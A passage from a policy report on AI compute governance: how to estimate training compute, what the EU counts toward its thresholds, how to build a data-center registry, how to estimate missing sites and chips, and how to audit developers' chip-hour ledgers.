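The model method needs no information about chips:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that each parameter requires for each token.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual text and works backward through the model. For each parameter, it calculates how a small change in the parameter would affect the error, which takes a multiplication and an addition. It also calculates how a change in the incoming number would affect the error, because earlier layers produced that number and need correcting too. This takes another two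 operations, for a total of six per parameter for each token. The software adjusts the parameters only once per large batch of tokens, so that step adds very little computation.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Repeated text counts each time the model trains on it. Another model in the guidelines trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission counted 10 trillion tokens.

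The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of them. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Using the 40 billion gives the right figure, 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used all 600 billion would get 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which can matter when a model trains on very long documents.

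Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is one of the few large models for which outsiders can try both methods. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens at 405 billion parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's record of hardware failures across 16,384 H100s over 54 days. At 40% utilization, those chips would have done 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 80% of the reported total. A run of about 67 days would explain the difference.

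When a developer releases a model for download, anyone can count its parameters, but the number of tokens has to come from the developer. If customers can use a model only through the developer's service, outsiders usually have neither number and must use the hardware method instead.

### How the errors combine

Suppose satellite images and permits suggest that a site has 100,000 H100s, and the developer has announced that it trained a model there in roughly three months. An official still wouldn't know how many of the chips were used to train that model.

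| Input | Best guess | Range | Run size if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site | 100,000 | 71,000–140,000 | 1.2–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Share working on the run | 70% | 50–100% | 1.2–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utilization | 30% | 20–45% | 1.1–2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Duration | 90 days | 60–135 days | 1.1–2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The best guesses give 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would be about 4 × 10²⁵ if all four inputs were at the low end and about 7 × 10²⁶ if all were at the high end. The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. The first two ranges in the table extend about a factor of 1.4 either way, and the other two extend a factor of 1.5. To combine them, the analyst takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.1. If each input has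 an 80% chance of being within its range and the errors are unrelated, there is an 80% chance that the run was between 0.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The official can therefore be confident that the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP but can't tell whether it passed 10²⁶. A single mistake may also distort more than one estimate. If the developer began serving customers from the site after two months and the official missed the change, the official would overestimate both the length of the run and the share of chips used for training.

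### What the EU tells developers to count

Developers have much better information, but they still have to decide which computation to count. The Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Does it count toward the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) | Yes, including text the developer discards |
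| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

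Developers may use either method, or another of their own, if they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure, but they must document their assumptions. A developer using the hardware method must also exclude recalculated results from its utilization figure, since the chips spend time on them.

A 30% margin is narrower than outsiders can achieve, but it still matters near a threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the initial training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total afterward.

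The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A registry elsewhere could adopt the same list so that developers do the calculation only once, although the list produces some odd results.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, keeps the best tenth and trains a new model with 40 billion parameters on it. Generating a token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so generating the data takes 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the new model takes 6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the data took more than 30 times as much compute as the training itself.

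Under the EU's rules, the total is about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer made all the synthetic data publicly accessible, the total would fall to 2.4 × 10²³, although the model would be the same. The Commission allows this exemption because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for a developer that finds the data online, but much less sense for the company that generated it. In both cases, a registry could ask for the compute used for generation as a separate figure.

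Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because the model generates much of its own training material. Each token the model writes while attempting a task takes two operations per parameter, and learning from that token takes six more. If the developer discards half of the attempts, the total rises to ten operations per parameter for each token used for learning. An analyst who knew only the number of those tokens and counted six operations per parameter for each would miss 40% of the compute.

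Outsiders using the hardware method can make a larger error in the opposite direction, because a site would look the same from above whether its chips were doing initial training or reinforcement learning. In 60 days, 100,000 H100s would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of initial training at 30% utilization, but only 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning at 10% utilization.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that the link between initial training compute and capabilities has weakened as developers rely more on techniques such as reinforcement learning and data generation. A registry entry that lists compute separately for initial training and each of these techniques would remain useful if a legislature later changed which of them count.

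### Where one run ends and another begins

Developers often build several products from one initial training run, and the Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the same model. Suppose the initial run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the first release added 1 × 10²⁵ and an update built on that release added 3 × 10²⁵. The updated model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although no single stage reached 10²⁶. An official who looked at each stage separately would not notice that the model had passed 10²⁶.

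The opposite mistake is to add the totals of the two releases, 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, but the developer used only 1.2 × 10²⁶, because the second total already includes the first. A registry can avoid both errors by giving each training stage its own entry, linked to the model it started from. A model's total is then the sum of the entries in its chain of links, while the developer's total is the sum of all its entries, each counted once.

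If a different company modifies the model, the Commission considers that company the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A registry of large runs shouldn't copy this rule, because it would leave out a modification of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still needs a large cluster.

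Abandoned runs also need a different rule from the EU's. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model, finds a serious flaw, starts again from scratch and finishes after another 9 × 10²⁵. The EU total for the finished model would appear to be 9 × 10²⁵, because the failed attempt contributed only lessons for the staff. But the developer used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total and may still have the flawed model, so the registry should keep the first run as an entry marked "abandoned". A run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy still counts as one run.

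The title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates that developers use most of their R&D compute for other work, such as experiments. A list of released models would therefore account for less than half of that compute, even if its figures were perfect.

### One run at several sites

A developer can also spread a run over several data centers. Google trained its first Gemini model this way, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them aren't public. One reason to do this is that it is easier to find enough electricity for several medium-sized sites than for one enormous one. But chips in different places exchange data more slowly, which makes training less efficient.

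The registry records such a run as one entry linked to several sites, and the run's size is the sum of the work done at each. But a rule that applies only to single clusters could miss it. Suppose the law requires a report on any cluster of at least 100,000 H100s. A developer with five sites of 30,000 H100s each would have no cluster large enough to report, but its 150,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks at the usual 40% utilization if the sites worked together without losses.

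Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold using only hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The conclusion relies heavily on extrapolation, since the largest published run using the main technique he studied took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman also thinks the added cost makes evasion unattractive at present. He estimates that the hardware for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $3.8 billion, though lower thresholds would be far cheaper to evade.

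The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even if they combine several sites, and that governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Their argument is convincing for today's largest runs, since an order worth billions of dollars is hard to keep out of sales records. Tracking purchases would help less with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or lower, because many more companies could afford the chips. Reinforcement learning may also make runs easier to spread across sites, because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

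Rahman recommends combining chip tracking with whistleblower programs and inspections. A registry can start by adding up the chips each company owns or rents across all its sites and applying any reporting threshold to that total as well as to single clusters. This would cover a developer with five sites of 30,000 chips each, but only if the registry knows who uses each site.

### What developers still publish

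OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld that figure, the model's size and the hardware. Outsiders now have developers' compute figures for some large models but only estimates for others, as Rahman's collected figures show.

| Model | Training compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek |
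| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Meta |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |

Both developers that reported a figure had released their models for download. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the table, and Rahman gives no figure for any frontier model released in 2026.

Developers disclose even less about reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of such models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They had to base much of their advice to the Commission on informal conversations with companies' employees.

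The number of runs that need an estimate is also growing. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models that its researchers believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A small office could investigate ten runs individually, but it would need developers to report the figures for 200.

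### How much compute each developer uses

If a developer publishes nothing about a run, officials can still estimate how much compute it had available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five US developers at the end of 2025. These cover compute for research, training and inference, whether the developer rents its chips or gets them from a parent company. The last column of the table is calculated from Epoch's medians, assuming every chip was used for one run at 40% utilization.

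| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.7 days |

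No developer would use its chips this way, since the chips are spread across many sites and much of the capacity serves customers. But the times are so short that a shortage of chips is no reason to think any of the five stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence, because OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total compute in terms of power. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to chips much as it does for single sites, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that the figures include cooling and other building loads.

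Epoch made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing that by typical rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Neither method is likely to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

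For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. OpenAI is a competitor and has reasons to skew the number, which doesn't fit well with Anthropic's spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo implies that Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power. This may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google.

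The sites provide a partial check. Epoch estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic probably also uses a second campus, in Mississippi, which had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. It also rents Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, so a total above a million is plausible. The Indiana campus is also a rare case in which a registry could identify a site's user from public evidence.

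The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest because outsiders have to guess how each parent company divides its chips among its lab, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the ranges involve some guesswork. The dataset doesn't yet cover any Chinese developers.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the world's operating AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after allowing three months for buyers to install new chips. On these figures, the five developers used 38% of the world's operating AI compute.

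A developer's total compute sets only a very loose limit on its largest run. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. If it had used the entire research half of its year-end capacity for one 90-day run at 40% utilization, the run would have reached 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 40 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. An official could use this calculation to reject an absurd claim, but not to estimate the size of an actual run.

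### Which fields outsiders can fill

| Field in a run entry | What outsiders can usually find | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its name, if it announces the model | Any run it keeps to itself |
| Dates | The release date and sometimes a rough training period | The start and end of each stage |
| Chips and sites | Likely sites and their capacity | Which chips worked on the run |
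| Utilization and number format | A plausible range | Measured values |
| Parameters | An exact count for downloadable models | The count for other models, and how many each token uses |
| Training tokens | A figure only if the developer publishes it | The number at each stage, with repeats |
| Earlier model | Sometimes a statement in the announcement | Confirmation, and the earlier model's compute |
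| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Often whether the developer used them | The compute for each |
| Total compute | An estimate within a factor of two or so, if the site and dates are known | A figure within about 30% |

A registry that can make only a few requests should ask for chip-hours, utilization, active parameters and tokens at each stage of training. None of these would reveal what text the developer used or how the model works, though companies may still consider them trade secrets. Officials could then calculate the size of the initial training from chip-hours and utilization, calculate it again from parameters and tokens, and check whether the results agree before deciding whether to ask for the company's logs.

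## Combining the sources and measuring what is missing

Permits, questionnaires, sales records and satellite images often give different values for the same field. Officials need a consistent way to combine them into one entry per site before they can estimate how much the registry leaves out.

### One entry from several sources

Officials can match permits and directory listings by parcel of land, but sales records and announcements seldom identify a parcel, so officials have to match them by comparing the owner, town, size and date. Identifiers that another agency has already assigned save some of this work. The tracker described in Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* uses facility numbers from the US Environmental Protection Agency, among other records. A registry should also give each site a permanent number of its own, because owners and project names change.

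Matching records also depends on how a site's boundaries are defined. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, even if no network connects them. This definition suits sales records, which may give only a town. But it can group chips that can't work together on one job, so each entry needs to list the chips and network links separately for each building.

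After officials match the records, they should keep the value from each source instead of overwriting older values. The table shows invented records of the chips at the Ohio campus.

| Source | Date | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's announcement | January 2026 | 60,000 planned |
| Server maker's delivery records | June 2026 | 50,000 delivered |
| Cooling equipment in a satellite image | August 2026 | 36,000–70,000 |
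| Cloud company's survey answer | September 2026 | 48,000 installed |

A written rule then picks the value the entry displays. For installed chips, the rule could use the owner's count first, then the seller's deliveries, then an estimate from power, but it would never use a plan. Here the entry shows 48,000, and the other 2,000 may be spares. If the owner had answered 20,000, that figure would fall outside the satellite range, and the rule should require someone to phone the company, since the answer might have covered only one of the two buildings.

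The ranking of sources should differ by field. A utility's meter readings are better evidence of power use than the owner's announcement, and the developer knows more than the landlord about who uses the chips. Officials should set the ranking before they see any conflicts, so that two officials would resolve a conflict the same way and a company that disputes its entry can see how they reached it. Averaging conflicting figures is a poor substitute for ranking, because the average of a planned figure and a counted one is a number that no source reported.

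Some figures appear to conflict only because they are from different dates. Epoch AI lists the Stargate campus in Abilene at 206 MW of IT power on 24 March 2026, when two buildings were operating, and now lists it at 824 MW. Both figures can be right, and a registry that keeps dated values can show how fast the site grew.

### Grading confidence and keeping entries current

Each field needs its own confidence grade, because officials may be sure of a site's address but only be guessing at its user. Epoch marks each owner and user as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and records whether each chip count came from a company or an estimate. It names an owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71.

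Such labels are more useful if officials tie them to evidence. "Confident" could require a statement from a company with direct knowledge and a second source that agrees with it. A single good source would justify "likely", and an inference from the owner's usual habits would be "speculative". Officials can test the labels when a company later discloses the facts. If only half of the "likely" identifications turn out to be right, the standard for that label is too generous.

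Grades also let a registry calculate stricter and looser totals from the same records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected 825 systems but analyzed 470. It left out 113 that were only planned, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have been spread over several places and 15 with weak evidence. The other 99 fell outside its definition, mostly because they were too small. The paper tried to mark a system as a possible duplicate only if the estimated chance was above 25%.

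Entries must change when chips are added, moved or retired. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which covers the same dataset, says that researchers create a new record, linked to the old one, if a cluster's performance rises by more than 20% or most of its chips change. This percentage threshold can miss large additions at the biggest sites. The owner of Colossus 2, which has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, could add 220,000 more without triggering a new record. A registry could require an update when a cluster grows by 20% or 10,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is smaller.

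When chips move to a new site, officials should close the chips' record at the old site on the day the chips leave and open one at the new site when they arrive. While the chips are in transit, officials should keep them in a temporary record under the owner's name. Otherwise the registry would count them twice or lose them, and nobody would notice if a shipment never arrived.

Companies rarely announce when they remove chips, so removals are easier to miss than additions. Epoch's chip counts stay constant until someone adds a new record, so removed chips can remain in the total indefinitely. Population registers have the same problem with people who die or emigrate, as a *Preface* in the *Journal of Official Statistics* explains. One remedy is to lower a value's confidence grade if nobody has confirmed it for a year.

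### Estimating missing sites from two lists

Accurate, current entries don't show how many sites are missing, but statisticians can estimate that number by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. *Capture–Recapture Sampling and Indirect Sampling* describes the classic case, in which researchers net some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and cast the net again the next day. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Two lists of sites can take the place of the two catches.

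For example, a research group's list has 120 data centers and a commercial directory has 90, with 60 on both. Two-thirds of the directory's sites are on the research group's list, which suggests that the group found two-thirds of all sites:

*estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180*

Together the lists contain 150 different sites (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 are missing. Allowing only for chance, the standard error formula gives a 95% range of roughly 161 to 198 sites in total, or 11 to 48 missing.

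The calculation also depends on assumptions that real lists seldom meet. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), which counts Polish employers with open jobs, gives four: every unit has the same chance of being on a list, the lists have no false entries, the lists are independent of each other, and records are matched across them without error.

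Missed matches make the estimate too high. If officials fail to recognize 10 of the 60 shared sites, the estimate becomes 120 × 90 ÷ 50, or 216, and the number missing appears to be 56. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), a study of AI restaurant recommendations, had this problem when it compared Google's listings with Foursquare's. Strict name matching gave a useless estimate. The researchers then checked 120 apparently unmatched Foursquare entries by hand and found that 33% were on the Google list. After correcting for this and removing duplicates and stale entries, they estimated that Google's listings covered about 51% of the places that either kind of list might include.

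According to *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019), correcting for matching errors usually requires estimating how common they are, which may mean collecting more data. A registry of large data centers can avoid most of that work because staff can check every unmatched site by hand, with only 90 to check in the example.

False entries also raise the estimate. Each canceled project or misidentified warehouse that appears only in the directory adds two sites to the estimated total, because the calculation multiplies the directory's 90 entries by 120 ÷ 60.

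### Lists that share their sources

Lists of data centers are more likely to have the opposite problem. If the research group and the directory both rely on news reports and permits, they will tend to find the same well-publicized sites and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose the country has 250 sites, of which 70 have attracted no publicity. Both lists draw only on the other 180, so the calculation gives a total of 180, and officials think 30 sites are missing when the real number is 100.

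Some of the public lists available today draw on earlier ones, so the overlap among them is weak evidence of the total. Epoch AI found some of the sites in its data center database, including Abilene, through its earlier list of clusters. Ungovr's tracker uses both Epoch lists as its baseline.

A third list from a different kind of source can expose the problem. Suppose utilities list 100 large computing customers, regardless of press coverage, and 60 of these are among the 150 sites already on file. The first two lists together then cover about 60% of all sites, which gives a total of about 150 ÷ 0.6, or 250. The 40 new sites bring the registry to 190, so about 60 are still missing.

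The third list also shows how closely the first two are related. Of the utilities' 100 customers, 48 are on the research group's list and 36 are in the directory. If those two lists were unrelated, about 17 of the customers (48% of 36) would be on both, but 24 are. Officials can't do this check with only two lists, because they don't know how many sites are on neither.

Utility records leave out sites that generate all their own electricity, so comparing them with air permits for on-site power plants could cause the reverse error. Sites on one list would tend to be missing from the other, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The Polish study adapted its method to allow for this kind of negative relationship.

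Officials could also get an independent list by drawing 50 counties at random and examining every building there with large cooling equipment. If they found 25 AI data centers and 20 were already in the registry, its coverage would be about 80%, with a 95% range from roughly 60% to 90%. Visits to the other five might show that two were ordinary server farms, which would raise the figure to 20 out of 23, or 87%. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registries by remote sensing, makes a similar correction by measuring errors on a checked sample and adjusting the raw estimate. It includes the remaining uncertainty in the result.

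### A test with a known answer

Italy's statistics office has tested these methods on businesses. In *Population Size Estimation Using Multiple Incomplete Lists with Overcoverage*, Di Cecco, Di Zio and colleagues (2018) estimated the number of separate premises of Italian companies with at least 50 employees. They used five lists, including the Chamber of Commerce register, the Yellow Pages and accident insurance records. The office had surveyed all of these companies, so the researchers could compare their estimates with an official count of 196,587 premises.

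The lists together had 298,253 entries. About 130,000 of these were not in the survey, and the survey had 28,519 premises that the lists missed. A simple model that treated the lists as unrelated, apart from whether an entry was genuine, estimated 223,648 premises, 14% above the official count. The three best models allowed for links between lists and came within about 3% of the official count.

One of those three got the total right by luck. It wrongly estimated that the lists had missed nothing, but an error in its count of false entries canceled the mistake. A government that tested only the total would have accepted this model, even though it was badly wrong about the number of missing premises, which is what a compute registry needs. Di Cecco and colleagues also found in simulations that models without links between lists underestimated the total, as in the data center example.

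Their method normally needs at least four lists, and they had hundreds of thousands of entries. A registry with a few hundred sites has too little data to choose reliably among such models. It would do better to publish several simple estimates from different pairs of lists and investigate why they disagree.

### Missing sites and missing compute

In ordinary business statistics, the missing units are usually small. The US Department of Agriculture checks for farms missing from the mailing list for its agricultural census. Its statistics service, NASS, reports that these farms tended to have little land, production or sales, and some were too small to appear in any agricultural source. Italy's 1991 industrial census missed about 200,000 business premises but only 400,000 employees, an average of two per location, according to *Improving the coverage of the Economic Census by integrating the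 Business Register* (2016).

Most missing data centers are probably small too, but a single large one could have more compute than all the others combined. Thirty missing sites with 2,000 H100-equivalents each would have 60,000 in total. If one of them were instead the size of Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, which Epoch puts at 637,000, the total would be more than ten times as large. The five largest of Epoch's 96 sites have about a quarter of the total IT power.

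Officials can reduce this problem by running capture-recapture separately for large and small sites. But there may be only a few dozen large sites, so a single missed match would noticeably change the result. Officials also need a method that counts compute directly.

### The national chip balance

A balance compares the chips that entered the country with those in the registry:

*unexplained remainder = chips sold into the country − exports − retirements − chips not yet installed − registered chips*

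The table gives an invented example.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips sold into the country, all years | 13.7 million |
| Later exported | −0.8 million |
| Retired | −0.2 million |
| Delivered but not yet installed | −2.7 million |
| **Installed stock** | **10 million, give or take 2 million** |
| Registered | −7 million, give or take 0.7 million |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **3 million, give or take about 2.1 million** |

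If the two errors are independent, officials can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(2² + 0.7²) ≈ 2.1, which puts the remainder between about 0.9 and 5.1 million. Officials can be fairly confident that the registry is incomplete, but they don't know whether it lacks a tenth of the country's compute or half.

The estimate of chips awaiting installation needs particular care when sales are growing quickly. With Epoch's three-month installation delay and sales growing 2.5 times a year, these chips make up about a fifth of all the compute ever sold, which is the 2.7 million in the table. If installation takes only two months, the figure falls to 1.9 million and the remainder rises to 3.8 million.

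The registered total must also come from evidence other than sales. If officials filled blank entries with estimates of how many chips each company bought, the remainder would shrink even though no more chips had been found, because the same sales would be on both sides of the subtraction. Epoch faces this problem in its own data. It estimates how many chips xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so it avoids using that estimate to analyze the same sites. If a registry records the source of every value, officials can exclude entries based on sales from the balance.

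### Why the balance cannot find one cluster

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, but it is only 1% of the stock in the example. The uncertainty in the remainder is 21 times the size of that cluster. If an owner secretly installed one, the remainder would rise from 3.0 to 3.1 million, and officials could not distinguish the increase from an error in chip prices. Even with a complete registry, a hidden project would need more than 2.1 million H100-equivalents to stand out, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has.

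To detect 100,000 unregistered chips, officials would need to know the stock and the registered total to within about 70,000 chips each, which is less than 1% of the stock. In the best public test of the sales method, Epoch's estimate was off by about 7%.

Officials could reduce the error somewhat by using shorter periods, comparing one quarter's deliveries with the chips registered about three months later. If deliveries were 2.7 million chips, give or take 15%, the error from the delivery estimate alone would be about 400,000 chips, still enough for four clusters.

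Splitting the balance by company is more useful, because it shows officials whom to approach. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did this for the end of 2024. Its dataset included 118,000 of Microsoft's H100s, while public evidence implied that Microsoft owned between 475,000 and 855,000. It included 8,000 of the 170,000 H100s that Google had reportedly acquired that year. The public figures were unverified, but gaps this large would justify contacting the companies even if the figures were wrong by half.

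Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, partly because developers may be able to spread a large run over many small sites. They propose locating individual chips and then monitoring them, for example through inspections and security cameras. This avoids the weakness of the balance, which can't show which chips are missing because it subtracts national totals.

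### How much accuracy each use needs

For early warning, the most important number is the chance that the registry lacks a large cluster. Officials can estimate it by checking whether clusters that come to light independently, through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or the county lottery, were already registered. Suppose 20 clusters of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents came to light this way and all 20 were in the registry. If the true miss rate were 14%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 clusters without a miss, and many countries will never have that many. The calculation also covers only owners who behave like those in the sample, so it would understate the chance of missing a deliberately hidden cluster.

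A regulator enforcing a compute threshold depends more on the field that names each site's user. It would have no developer to contact for 25 of the 96 sites in Epoch's figures, no matter how good the power estimates were. Grid planners need a separate coverage figure for each region.

The example falls well short of what an international agreement requires. The remainder of 0.9 to 5.1 million H100-equivalents is enough for 9 to 51 clusters of 100,000 each. It could all be at small commercial sites, but the other parties could not confirm that from the balance.

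### An accuracy statement

A government could publish these limits with each edition of the registry. The table uses the balance above and otherwise invented figures.

| Measure | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by compute | 70%, with a range of about 57–89% | Chip balance |
| Error in IT power | 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 | Comparison with meter readings |
| Error in the user field | User known for 74% of sites; 18 of 20 names checked were right | Later disclosures |
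| Age of entries | Half of registered compute confirmed in the past three months; 10% not for over a year | Dates in the entries |
| Chance of missing a cluster of 100,000 or more | None of 20 missed; the true rate could be up to 14% | Independent discoveries |
| Chance of missing a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 | 8 of 20 missed, or 40%, with a range of 19–64% | Independent discoveries |

Officials should weight the age of entries by compute, as they would a response rate. They should also recalculate the figures in earlier statements whenever they change a method. If a better sales estimate raised the estimated stock from 10 million to 11 million, coverage would fall from 70% to 64% even though the registry had lost no entries.

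Publishing too much detail could make later editions worse. Epoch hides the names of Chinese systems in its cluster dataset and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because of reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open. Detailed miss rates could also help someone choose a size and location that officials are likely to overlook. The government could publish national miss rates for broad size groups and keep the regional figures for its own staff.

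## Checking what companies report

Outsiders can rarely tell who used a site's chips or for what, so a registry has to rely partly on companies' own answers and needs a way to check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this check into two questions: whether the chips an auditor can see did the work the company claims, and whether the company also used chips the auditor can't see.

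Checking how a developer used the chips it reported requires different evidence from checking whether it reported all the chips it used. Suppose a developer reports that it used half of its 30,000 H100s for training and half to serve customers. If it really used 25,000 for training, the job records from those chips could reveal it. But if a subsidiary rented another 10,000 H100s abroad, every record from the original 30,000 could be accurate, and the auditor would need invoices, sales records or a tip to find the others.

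### A ledger in chip-hours

Compute accounting combines the two questions in one calculation. The auditor starts with the chip-hours the company had available in a period and subtracts those used for work the auditor can confirm. As Scher and Thiergart describe the method, a data center's operator keeps a register of what its chips do, lets a verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation.

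The table shows an invented ledger for the developer that rents 30,000 H100s in Ohio.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 30,000 H100s for 90 days | 64.8 million |
| One declared training run | −38.0 million |
| Serving customers | −14.0 million |
| Experiments | −6.0 million |
| Safety tests and monitoring | −1.8 million |
| Idle or under repair | −3.0 million |
| **Unexplained** | **2.0 million** |

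At 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, 2 million chip-hours amount to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company hiding a run would try to be efficient, so the auditor should also assume 50% utilization on 8-bit numbers, which gives 7.2 × 10²⁴. Both results are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the other entries are right, the developer can't have hidden a run that reached the threshold on these chips during the quarter.

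However, the other entries may be wrong. If up to 10% of the 62.8 million explained chip-hours could be false, up to 6.3 million more may have gone to something else. That raises the total in doubt to 8.3 million chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, and the auditor can no longer rule out a hidden run above the threshold. Idle time needs particular care because it leaves no output to examine. The auditor also has to carry unexplained hours forward, since 2 million in each of four quarters would be enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

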